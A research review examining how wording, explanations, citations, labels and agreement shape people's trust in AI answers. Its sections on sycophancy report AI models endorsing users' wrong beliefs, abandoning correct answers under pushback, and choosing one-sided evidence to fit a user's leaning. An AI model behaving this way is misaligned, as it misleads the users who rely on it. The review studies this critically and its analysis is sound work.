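Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one example of an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture was morally acceptable. The researchers planted errors in most of the explanations and reworded the explanations to sound hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their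 agreement with the model's verdict and their stated trust in it varied little with the wording.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. However, their percentages for the three wording groups seem to include explanations with no planted error, because all three are lower than the roughly 58% of flawed explanations that people flagged overall. People also flagged 15.5% of the sound explanations. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, as well as worse at finding real ones.

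Wording has a clearer effect when people judge how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to make this judgment about language models' answers to exam and trivia questions. Each answer began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of its actual confidence. The more certainty the statement expressed, the more confident people were that the answer was right.

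The researchers then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer). In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still didn't choose more right answers on the multiple-choice questions, probably because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

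A moderately confident AI answer can be more persuasive than a highly confident one. In an experiment for *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) recorded 304 people's beliefs about factual claims and matters of opinion before and after an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but led fewer of them to switch sides.

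Hedges can protect people from an AI's errors if they appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a collaborative task in which people accepted 59% of an AI's wrong contributions when it didn't hedge. When the researchers added hedges to only the wrong contributions, acceptance of them fell to 34%. When the AI hedged based on its own uncertainty, it hedged 29 wrong contributions and 13 right ones. Acceptance then fell by about 16 percentage points for the errors it hedged and 18 points for correct contributions overall, though neither drop was statistically significant. If both drops were real, this hedging reduced acceptance of correct contributions about as much as acceptance of the hedged errors.

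Models rarely hedge unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that they hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If a reader thinks an answer has an even chance of being right, then on these figures a hedge should lower that chance to about 31%, but the absence of a hedge should raise it to only about 54%. A hedge is therefore more informative than an assured tone, which is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

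Friendliness can mislead people too. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong answers when it wrote warmly. The increase for right answers was not statistically significant.

Other changes of style seem to do little. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a preset ranking, and rank them again. Matching the AI's manner to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on their decisions. Framing the same evidence around the participant's circumstances and values raised the proportion who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, but participants did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or correct.

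### Length and fluency

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones between 24 and 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones.

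Longer explanations made people more confident in right and wrong answers alike, but did not help them tell the two apart. Given one right and one wrong answer, people who saw long explanations would rate the right one more likely to be correct about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the nine-word version, the figure was 57%, which was not meaningfully different from 54%.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people spotted an estimated 54% of errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. It suggests that a medium length is best, but the result can't support a recommended length because only seven of the answers were wrong. Each percentage is therefore based on two or three questions, which may also have differed in difficulty.

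Fluency is a poor sign of knowledge in a language model, although a person who explains a medical condition smoothly has usually studied it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that models' answers are often fluent and convincing even when they are wrong.

### Cited sources

Kim and colleagues tested sources and explanations in the same experiment. They gave 308 people a fictional AI's answers to difficult yes/no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The answers were right half the time and came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people's final answer matched the AI's.

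| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the differences between rows are more informative. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

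This improvement depended on the sources being real, relevant and mostly accurate, so that they could contradict a wrong answer. When this happened, 45 participants said they had overruled the AI. People opened at least one source for about 28% of the answers that had sources but no explanation. However, people who saw a wrong answer with sources were more confident in their final answer than people who saw it without sources.

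Citations can raise trust in an AI answer even when they are bad. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults, using answers from Google's AI search summaries on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links made people trust the answers more and feel more willing to share them, and broken, invalid or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

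In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions. The answers came with no links, relevant links, or links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with random links more than answers with no links, and trusted answers with relevant links most. One link raised trust as much as five. People moved their mouse over a link to see where it led in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with links.

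The two sets of results are compatible. Sources protect people from an AI's mistake when they read the sources and the sources contradict the mistake. If a system invents its links, or finds pages that repeat its mistake, the links can make a wrong answer more convincing without helping anyone correct it.

### Written explanations

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often whether or not it was correct, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Researchers had hoped that explanations would expose an AI's mistakes by letting readers spot the faulty step. In an experiment with a language model, Kim and colleagues also found that an explanation alone raised agreement by 11 points when the answer was right and by about 5 when it was wrong.

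A person given an AI's answer can solve the problem alone, check the AI's explanation or simply accept the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argued that an explanation will reduce overreliance only if checking it takes less effort than solving the problem, and if being right is worth that effort.

Suppose an AI states that 8,633 is not a prime number. Testing this by hand could take more than twenty divisions, but if the AI adds that 8,633 is 89 × 97, one multiplication is enough to check the claim. But if an AI explains why a treaty failed by describing a minister's private motives, checking the explanation may take as much research as answering the original question.

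Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues supported the view that overreliance on AI is partly a choice about how much effort to spend checking its answers. When the task was harder, people who were given the AI's explanations used them and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only its prediction. Explanations that were harder to understand increased overreliance, while a bonus for doing the task well reduced it.

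Later results fit the same account. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but Brazil has 213 million people and the continent has 430 million. A reader could catch this without knowing anything about Brazil, and people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. In Park and colleagues' experiment, people noticed 69% of contradictions but only 39% of missing steps, which a reader can find only by working out what the argument needs.

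Palod and colleagues recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow the explanations but mostly couldn't solve the problems, so checking the answers was very hard for them. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

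The answers came from R1, a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. A second group also saw R1's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth group saw an explanation that another model wrote afterwards to support the answer, and a fifth saw one that gave arguments both for and against it.

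| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but the full reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. False trust, their main measure, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest in the group that saw both sides (40.9%).

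The experiment was also small. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. All the differences in how many wrong answers the groups accepted were smaller than that. Arguments on both sides may help people catch errors, but this experiment can't establish that they do.

The helpfulness ratings are better evidence that people can treat an explanation as a sign of competence. After each question, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the reasoning traces. Yet a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have shown how R1 reached its answer. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they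 found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

Explanations don't always increase confidence. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.7 or 5.8 out of 7, whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none. They also reported relying on the AI about equally in each case, but they were less confident when the AI's certainty was low.

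### Visible use of tools

Some AI models search the web, run calculations or examine parts of an image before they answer, and some interfaces show these steps. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to assess answers to 315 clinical cases, drawn mainly from medical exams and textbooks. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o, which answered without showing any reasoning. The physicians didn't know which model produced each answer. They compared the reasoning of the two o3 versions, then ranked all three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them.

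The physicians preferred the reasoning with tool use in 84% of cases. Citations of medical literature and guidelines were the main reason in 45% of those. The final answer from o3 with tools came first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for o3 without tools and 19% for GPT-4o.

The tools also changed the answers, so these results don't show that seeing tool use creates trust. With tools, o3 was right in 35% of cases, compared with about 22% without them. In one case, the model without tools recommended adenosine for a woman with asthma and a racing heart. With tools, it found a guideline that warned against adenosine for people with asthma, and correctly recommended verapamil. A physician may have preferred the second answer because it was medically better.

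When o3 was right, the physicians ranked its answer first 95% of the time when it used tools and 47% when it didn't. When it was wrong, they ranked it first 24% of the time with tools and 27% without. Yan and colleagues call this over-reliance, but one of the three answers had to come first even if all three were wrong. So these figures don't measure how often a physician would follow wrong advice. To isolate the effect of visible tool use, researchers would have to show physicians the same answer with and without the record of the steps behind it.

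### "AI" and "expert" labels

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore introduced the term "algorithm appreciation" for their finding that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. More recent experiments with language models often find that people judge content less favorably when it is labeled as AI-generated. Li and Aral showed people identical information and told them that it came from either generative AI or a traditional search. On average, people trusted the information less and were less willing to share it when they thought it came from AI. People with a college degree, people who had worked in technology and frequent users of AI trusted the AI results more than others did.

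The penalty also appears among experts, though it may not affect what they do. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI. The label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

An "expert" label can raise people's ratings of AI-written advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), people rated the quality of AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher with an "expert" label than with no label. Changing the label made little difference to ratings of advice written in an expert's style. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) also reports that an expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable, but that the style of the advice affected ratings more consistently. Neither result shows how many people would follow bad financial advice because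 it was labeled "expert".

Studies of AI labels conflict partly because they compare AI with different things. Logg and her colleagues compared an algorithm with other people in numerical judgements, where many people might expect a computer to do well. Li and Aral compared generative AI with a search engine, which people have used for decades. The same person could reasonably trust an algorithm more than a stranger's guess and less than a familiar search engine. In addition, Logg and her colleagues measured reliance, while Li and Aral measured trust.

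Experiments that let the content of answers vary can't isolate what makes an AI answer seem authoritative. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy than human ones, but the AI advisers also offered more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Neither kind of adviser changed how much people gave to charity.

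### Deference or a sensible use of the record

A source's past accuracy is usually better evidence than its tone or label, but people can use it only if they find out whether earlier answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested AI assistants that were either helpful or unhelpful on early questions and then all argued for wrong answers on the final ones. In one comparison, people who had received feedback on the early questions moved their confidence 39 percentage points towards a previously helpful assistant's answer and 24 points towards a previously unhelpful one's. Without feedback, an assistant's earlier helpfulness made no difference.

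The people who followed a previously helpful assistant to a wrong answer had seen it give good advice, so they were not necessarily deferring to authority. Those without feedback couldn't judge the assistant by its track record, so any influence it had on them must have come from something else, such as its arguments, its manner or their general beliefs about AI.

The same reasoning applies to the other signs of authority, such as citations. If cited answers have usually turned out to be right, it is sensible to give a citation some weight, even though a particular one may be worthless. It becomes deference when people see that the link leads to an unrelated page and still trust the answer because of the citation. In Kim and colleagues' study, some participants instead overruled the fictional AI because its own sources contradicted it.

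## Do people accept AI answers because they already agree with them?

People may trust an AI's answer more when it matches what they already think. Agreement can be good evidence, so this is confirmation bias only when people give it more weight than it deserves. The clearest danger is false confirmation, where the AI repeats a person's mistake and the person may stop checking because the answers match.

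### Pathologists who made the same error as the AI

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in 28 pathology experts, who estimated tumour cell percentages alone and later with an AI program. The program also marked each cell it had detected with a coloured dot. After every image, the experts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The experiment appears to be the same one reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

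The researchers first selected 216 judgements in which the expert's initial estimate, the program's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than 5 percentage points. The further the program's estimate was from the expert's initial one, the further the final estimate was from the program's. Each extra point in the first gap went with an extra 0.61 points in the second.

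This slope doesn't by itself show confirmation bias, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. An expert who always moves 39% of the way towards the program's estimate, however far away it is, will end up 61% of the original distance from it. The slope was also 0.52 among judgements that ended within 5 points of the correct figure, so it was not specific to shared errors.

They therefore compared how much weight the experts gave to near and distant advice. They used only judgements in which the expert's first and final estimates were both more than 5 points off. They divided these into near and distant advice at 15 points, the median distance between the expert's estimate and the program's. For near advice, they also required the program's estimate to be more than 5 points off in the same direction as the expert's.

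| | Advice within 15 points | Advice further away |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the program's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

When the program's estimate was close to an expert's wrong estimate, it influenced the final answer more than twice as much as the expert's own estimate did. When the two estimates were far apart, they had about equal influence. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias.

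The researchers had expected time pressure to make the bias worse, but the slope fell from 0.65 without a countdown to 0.56 with one. They suggest that hurried experts accept advice whether or not it agrees with them, so automation bias outweighs confirmation bias. A simpler reading is that the experts moved about 35% of the way towards the program when they had time and 44% when they didn't. The researchers did not repeat the comparison of near and distant advice under time pressure, which could have shown whether agreement mattered less. The fall in slope is also small enough to be due to chance.

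### Could unbiased experts have done the same?

The difference between the two weights on the program's estimate, 0.60 and 0.43, has a margin of error of about 0.35 in either direction, so the experts may have given near advice no extra weight. When advice is near, the expert's estimate and the program's are almost the same number, so it is hard to tell which one the final answer followed.

How the researchers selected cases may also have created some of the difference. Suppose the correct figure is 40%, an expert first estimates 20%, and the program gives 38%. If the expert moves to 37%, the final estimate is nearly right and the case drops out of the analysis, but if the expert moves only to 28%, the case stays in. The sample of distant advice therefore lost cases in which experts had followed good advice closely. The sample of near advice couldn't lose cases this way because it included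 only wrong advice, and an expert who adopted that advice would still be wrong.

Even a real difference might be reasonable. Because the program made large errors on some images, an estimate far from the expert's own was a warning that it might have failed. Suppose an expert is typically off by 10 points. The program is typically off by 5 points on four images in five and by 30 points on the fifth, and the expert can't tell which kind of image is on the screen. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best weights are as follows:

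| Distance between the two estimates | Chance that the program is working well | Best weight on its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 89% | 0.72 |
| 30 points | 33% | 0.33 |

An unbiased expert would therefore favour near advice even more strongly than the pathologists did. In the cases that Rosbach and colleagues selected, favouring near advice reinforced a mistake, but the pathologists had no way to know they were looking at one of those cases.

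The confidence scores have a similar problem. Experts and programs probably agree more often on clear images, and people feel surer about clear images with or without advice. The experts also rated their confidence when they worked alone, so the researchers could have compared ratings of the same image to see whether confidence rose more when the program agreed, but they reported only average confidence with AI.

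A cleaner experiment would collect each first estimate just before the advice and then choose the advice at random. If the correct figure is 40% and several experts estimate 50%, the program could show 48% to some of them and 32% to the others. Both figures are off by 8 points, but only 48% supports the experts' estimate. The analysis would include every case, whatever the final answer, and directly test the difference between near and distant advice. Participants would need to know how often the program fails, so that researchers could compare the weight they gave the advice with the best possible weight, as Zonca and colleagues did with moving dots. A group that received no advice would show how much estimates change on a second look.

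### Physicians, psychologists and civil servants

The term "false confirmation" comes from a 2024 study by Rikard Rosenbacke, in which medical professionals used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. According to Rosbach and colleagues, almost none of the physicians revised a wrong judgement after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study.

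That proportion doesn't mean the AI caused two thirds of the errors, because the physicians had already made these mistakes and most would presumably have kept to them without advice. False confirmation does harm only if the physician would otherwise have caught the mistake, for example by ordering another test or asking a colleague. To measure that harm, a study would need to compare physicians whose wrong judgement the AI confirmed with physicians who received no advice.

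Also in 2024, Anna Bashkirova and Dario Krpan asked mental-health professionals and students to make a preliminary diagnosis from a written case, then showed them a mock AI recommendation on how to handle it. Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more willing to accept it when it matched their diagnosis. Psychologists who considered themselves more expert were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their diagnosis. Their scepticism could be bias, but psychologists who really are more expert have better reason to doubt such recommendations.

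People can also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc named this "selective adherence". In a Dutch experiment published in 2023, they found it among members of the public. The effect was about as strong for advice from a human expert as for advice from an algorithm. They did not find it when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants. The second test came shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to the problem.

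People may also agree more with AI systems that make the same kinds of mistakes they do. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants agreed more often with a system whose errors resembled human ones than with an equally accurate system that made different errors. The system with different errors would be the more useful adviser because it would more often be right where the person was wrong.

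### Self-diagnosis with a voice assistant

In a November 2026 experiment, *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues avoided one weakness of the pathology study by randomly assigning whether the AI agreed with the participant. They gave each of 81 people eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a spoken AI recommendation, and chose again. The AI confirmed the participant's first choice in four cases and contradicted it in the other four.

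Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted it and in 1.2% when the AI confirmed it. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after confirmation and fell by only 0.09 points after contradiction. They took an estimated 4.7 seconds to decide after contradiction and 2.6 seconds after confirmation.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a human-like voice would strengthen these effects. One voice had audible breaths and hesitations, while the other was flat and synthetic. Participants found the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but the type of voice had no detectable effect on their choices, confidence or decision times. The confidence results were precise enough to make a large difference between the voices unlikely, but the choice results were not, because hardly anyone changed a confirmed diagnosis.

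Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that the changes in diagnosis could reflect automation bias alone. They may not reflect any bias, because someone who has just heard that their diagnosis is right has no reason to change it. Participants gave up their own view in nearly half of the cases where the AI contradicted them, which is evidence against a strong preference for agreement.

The researchers base their case for confirmation bias mainly on the uneven changes in confidence. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after confirmation, but this isn't true when people can switch diagnoses. Suppose a participant is 50% sure of a diagnosis, considers the other two equally likely, and believes that the AI is right 70% of the time. If the AI agrees, the participant should become 82% sure. If the AI names another diagnosis,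 the participant should switch to it and be 61% sure of that. Confidence rises in both cases, but much more after agreement. Participants in the study who switched did become slightly more confident, by 0.24 points.

The responses of participants who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it are better evidence of bias. Under the same assumptions, a participant who starts out 80% sure should rise to 95% if the AI agrees and fall to 59% if it disagrees, so contradiction should have the larger effect. Yet participants who kept their diagnosis lost only 0.36 points. They may have discounted unwelcome advice, or they may have kept their diagnosis because they already doubted the AI.

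Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also cite an experiment on advice from other people, in which participants could bet on their own judgement. Agreement raised their bets more than disagreement lowered them. They also took account of how strongly a partner agreed with them but not how strongly a partner disagreed, a difference that is hard to justify.

### How a question steers the answer

In all of these experiments, the researchers or a fixed program determined the advice. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user writes, so people can prompt it to agree with them and then be reassured by that agreement.

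This can happen with ordinary web searches too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes research in which people searched for terms like "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The search engine returned pages about risks, which strengthened their existing beliefs, and they did not notice that their own wording had narrowed the results.

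A chatbot can go further, because it writes a new answer for each user. In one set of tests that Batista and Griffiths cite, adding a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs an average of 63.7% of the time. In another, models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. This tendency to agree with users is called sycophancy, and it results partly from training models on people's ratings.

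When a question has no correct answer, the user's wording affects which arguments the chatbot mentions. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote two opening messages for each of 30 decisions, which differed only in which way the user was leaning. In one decision, the user could share $3 with a stranger, and was leaning towards sending a substantial amount in one message and little or nothing in the other. The chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to mention a consideration when it supported the user's leaning. The researchers sent the same messages to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. They found no trend in this imbalance since 2024.

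Every argument in such an answer may be true, but Batista and Griffiths show that true evidence can mislead even a perfectly rational user if it is selected to fit the user's view. They used a version of Wason's 2, 4, 6 task in which the real rule was "all three numbers are even". Suppose a user guesses "even numbers that go up by two", and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. There are 125,000 ordered sequences of three even numbers up to 100, and only 48 of them go up by two each time. If the user assumes the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule, the example favours the user's narrow rule over the real one by about 2,600 to 1.

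But if the chatbot chose the example to fit the guess, it would have offered something like 8, 10, 12 under either rule. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 1, so the example provides no evidence for either rule. Users who don't realise this will grow more certain of their guess with each example, whether the guess is right or wrong, and on average the group will get no closer to the truth.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and then two more sequences from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. After each sequence, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence in the guess on a 100-point scale. The table shows how many had found the rule by the end and how much their confidence had changed since the first round.

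| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the chatbot without special instructions. They also lost most of their confidence, which was justified for the roughly 70% who still had the wrong rule. In a fifth group, whose chatbot was instructed to flatter them and make them feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule.

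The discovery rate was 8.4% with fitting sequences and 14.1% with contradicting ones, a weaker contrast than the theory would suggest, because the difference could be due to chance. In the random group, 16.1% of people left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences, which may have distorted the confidence results. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better alone.

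### Effects on certainty, attitudes and trust

People often ask chatbots about quarrels, where the user's account is the only evidence the chatbot has. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but eleven AI models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average.

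In three experiments with 2,405 people, the researchers compared replies that took the user's side with replies that did not. Participants in two of the experiments imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, while the 800 people in the third discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. In the third experiment, people with a chatbot that took their side rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale (25% higher) and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, where participants rated themselves 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

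Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to either outcome. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that people rated the agreeable replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. It also reports that the agreeable chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, and suggests that this may explain the effect on apologies.

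The experiments had no group that made up its mind without AI, so the gap between the two chatbots could exist because one made people more self-righteous, the other made them less so, or both. Nobody had established who was in the wrong in the experiment on real conflicts, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right.

Agreeable chatbots can also make people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found this effect after short conversations in three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard chatbots, which were not instructed to agree or disagree,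 did not affect attitudes in this research.

### When AI advice pulls people away from their first view

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test, and it included a group that got no advice. Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions, such as how to invest money, what a taxpayer owed or whether to support a policy. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided at once or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

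The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth, even though about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, and 82% predicted that such a chatbot would widen the gap. The pattern was similar for moral and non-moral decisions, and for questions with and without a correct answer. Of the 30 decisions, only one, about how much people would pay for coffee, showed even weak evidence of people moving apart.

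On questions with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot also made modestly smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. The more agreeable version had no detectable effect on the gap between people with opposite leanings, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit but didn't widen the gap.

A chatbot that mostly agrees with people can still move them away from their first view. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this happens because users expect flattery and allow for it, so the remaining information helps them. As evidence, they point out that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than others did. But they didn't measure whether users made this allowance, and Rathje and colleagues found that people considered agreeable chatbots unbiased. A simpler explanation is that 38% of the considerations still opposed the user's view, and some of these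 may have been new to people who had thought about the question for only a minute.

That may also be why these results differ from those on personal conflicts. People can easily give up an initial preference about how to split $3 with a stranger, but someone who has quarrelled with a friend has a stake in being right. The chatbot in the $3 decision also had all the relevant facts, whereas one asked about a quarrel has only what the user chose to include.

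The studies also conflict on whether people like sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more agreeable chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng, Rathje and their colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots, but compared these with chatbots that withheld support or argued back. People may like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots provide.

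AI can sometimes change firmly held beliefs. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory, which a chatbot that follows the user's lead might not do. In Rahman and colleagues' own study of stock rankings, people who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking, although they considered its advice less correct. This shows that people can follow advice they have doubts about, but not that disagreement makes advice more persuasive, because these people had further to move.

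A chatbot's omissions seem to matter more than its flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than the amount of flattery did. Rathje and colleagues likewise traced the more extreme attitudes to one-sided facts, whereas validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. A chatbot with a neutral tone can therefore still mislead people by giving them only the facts that support their view.

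## How do memorable successes and failures change trust in AI?

Most people don't keep a record of how often an AI system has been right, so they may judge its reliability by the striking cases that come easily to mind. A user who remembers a chatbot miscounting the letters in a short word may forget hundreds of ordinary questions it answered correctly, and so think it fails more often than it does. Remembering a striking success can likewise lead a user to overestimate how reliable the system is.

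Losing trust after a failure isn't necessarily a bias, because a failure is evidence about how good the system is. Suppose a user thinks a new system is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or poor (right 70% of the time). A correct first answer raises the chance that the system is good from 50% to 58%, while a wrong one lowers it to 14%. The user should therefore react much more strongly to a failure than to a success.

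But if the failure follows 19 correct answers, the chance that the system is good is still 98%, and the user should expect about 95% of its future answers to be right. A user with availability bias, who recalls the failure but forgets the 19 successes, will expect about 74%.

Researchers have rarely tested this mechanism directly in people who use AI. A direct test would show all participants the same AI system's record, make one failure more vivid for half of them, and later ask what they remembered and how reliable they thought the system was. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) lists availability among the biases that may mislead lay users, but it is a discussion paper. The experiments below did not measure recall. Their results may fit the availability account, but some also fit negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than equally strong good news.

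### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people. Participants and a statistical model used the same data to forecast either how successful business students had been or how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In four of the studies, each participant first saw how accurate the model was, how accurate a human forecaster (usually the participant) was, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the human's would determine their bonus.

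The human forecasters' average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the airline passengers. Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This was true even of people who had seen the model outperform the human, although in one of the four studies the difference for this group could have been due to chance. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

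Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen only the model's results expected 15, which was closer to the true figure of 6. But people who had seen both sets of results overestimated the model's average error:

| Average error, in ranks | Model | Participant |
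|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen neither | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Expected by people who had seen both | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Actual error | 4.4 | 8.3 |

People who had seen both their own results and the model's estimated their own average error correctly but overestimated the model's by about half. This is better evidence of bias than their loss of confidence in the model, although a few extreme guesses could have raised the average estimate. Participants may have remembered the model's largest errors. But they also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, so they may have expected its errors to continue and their own to shrink.

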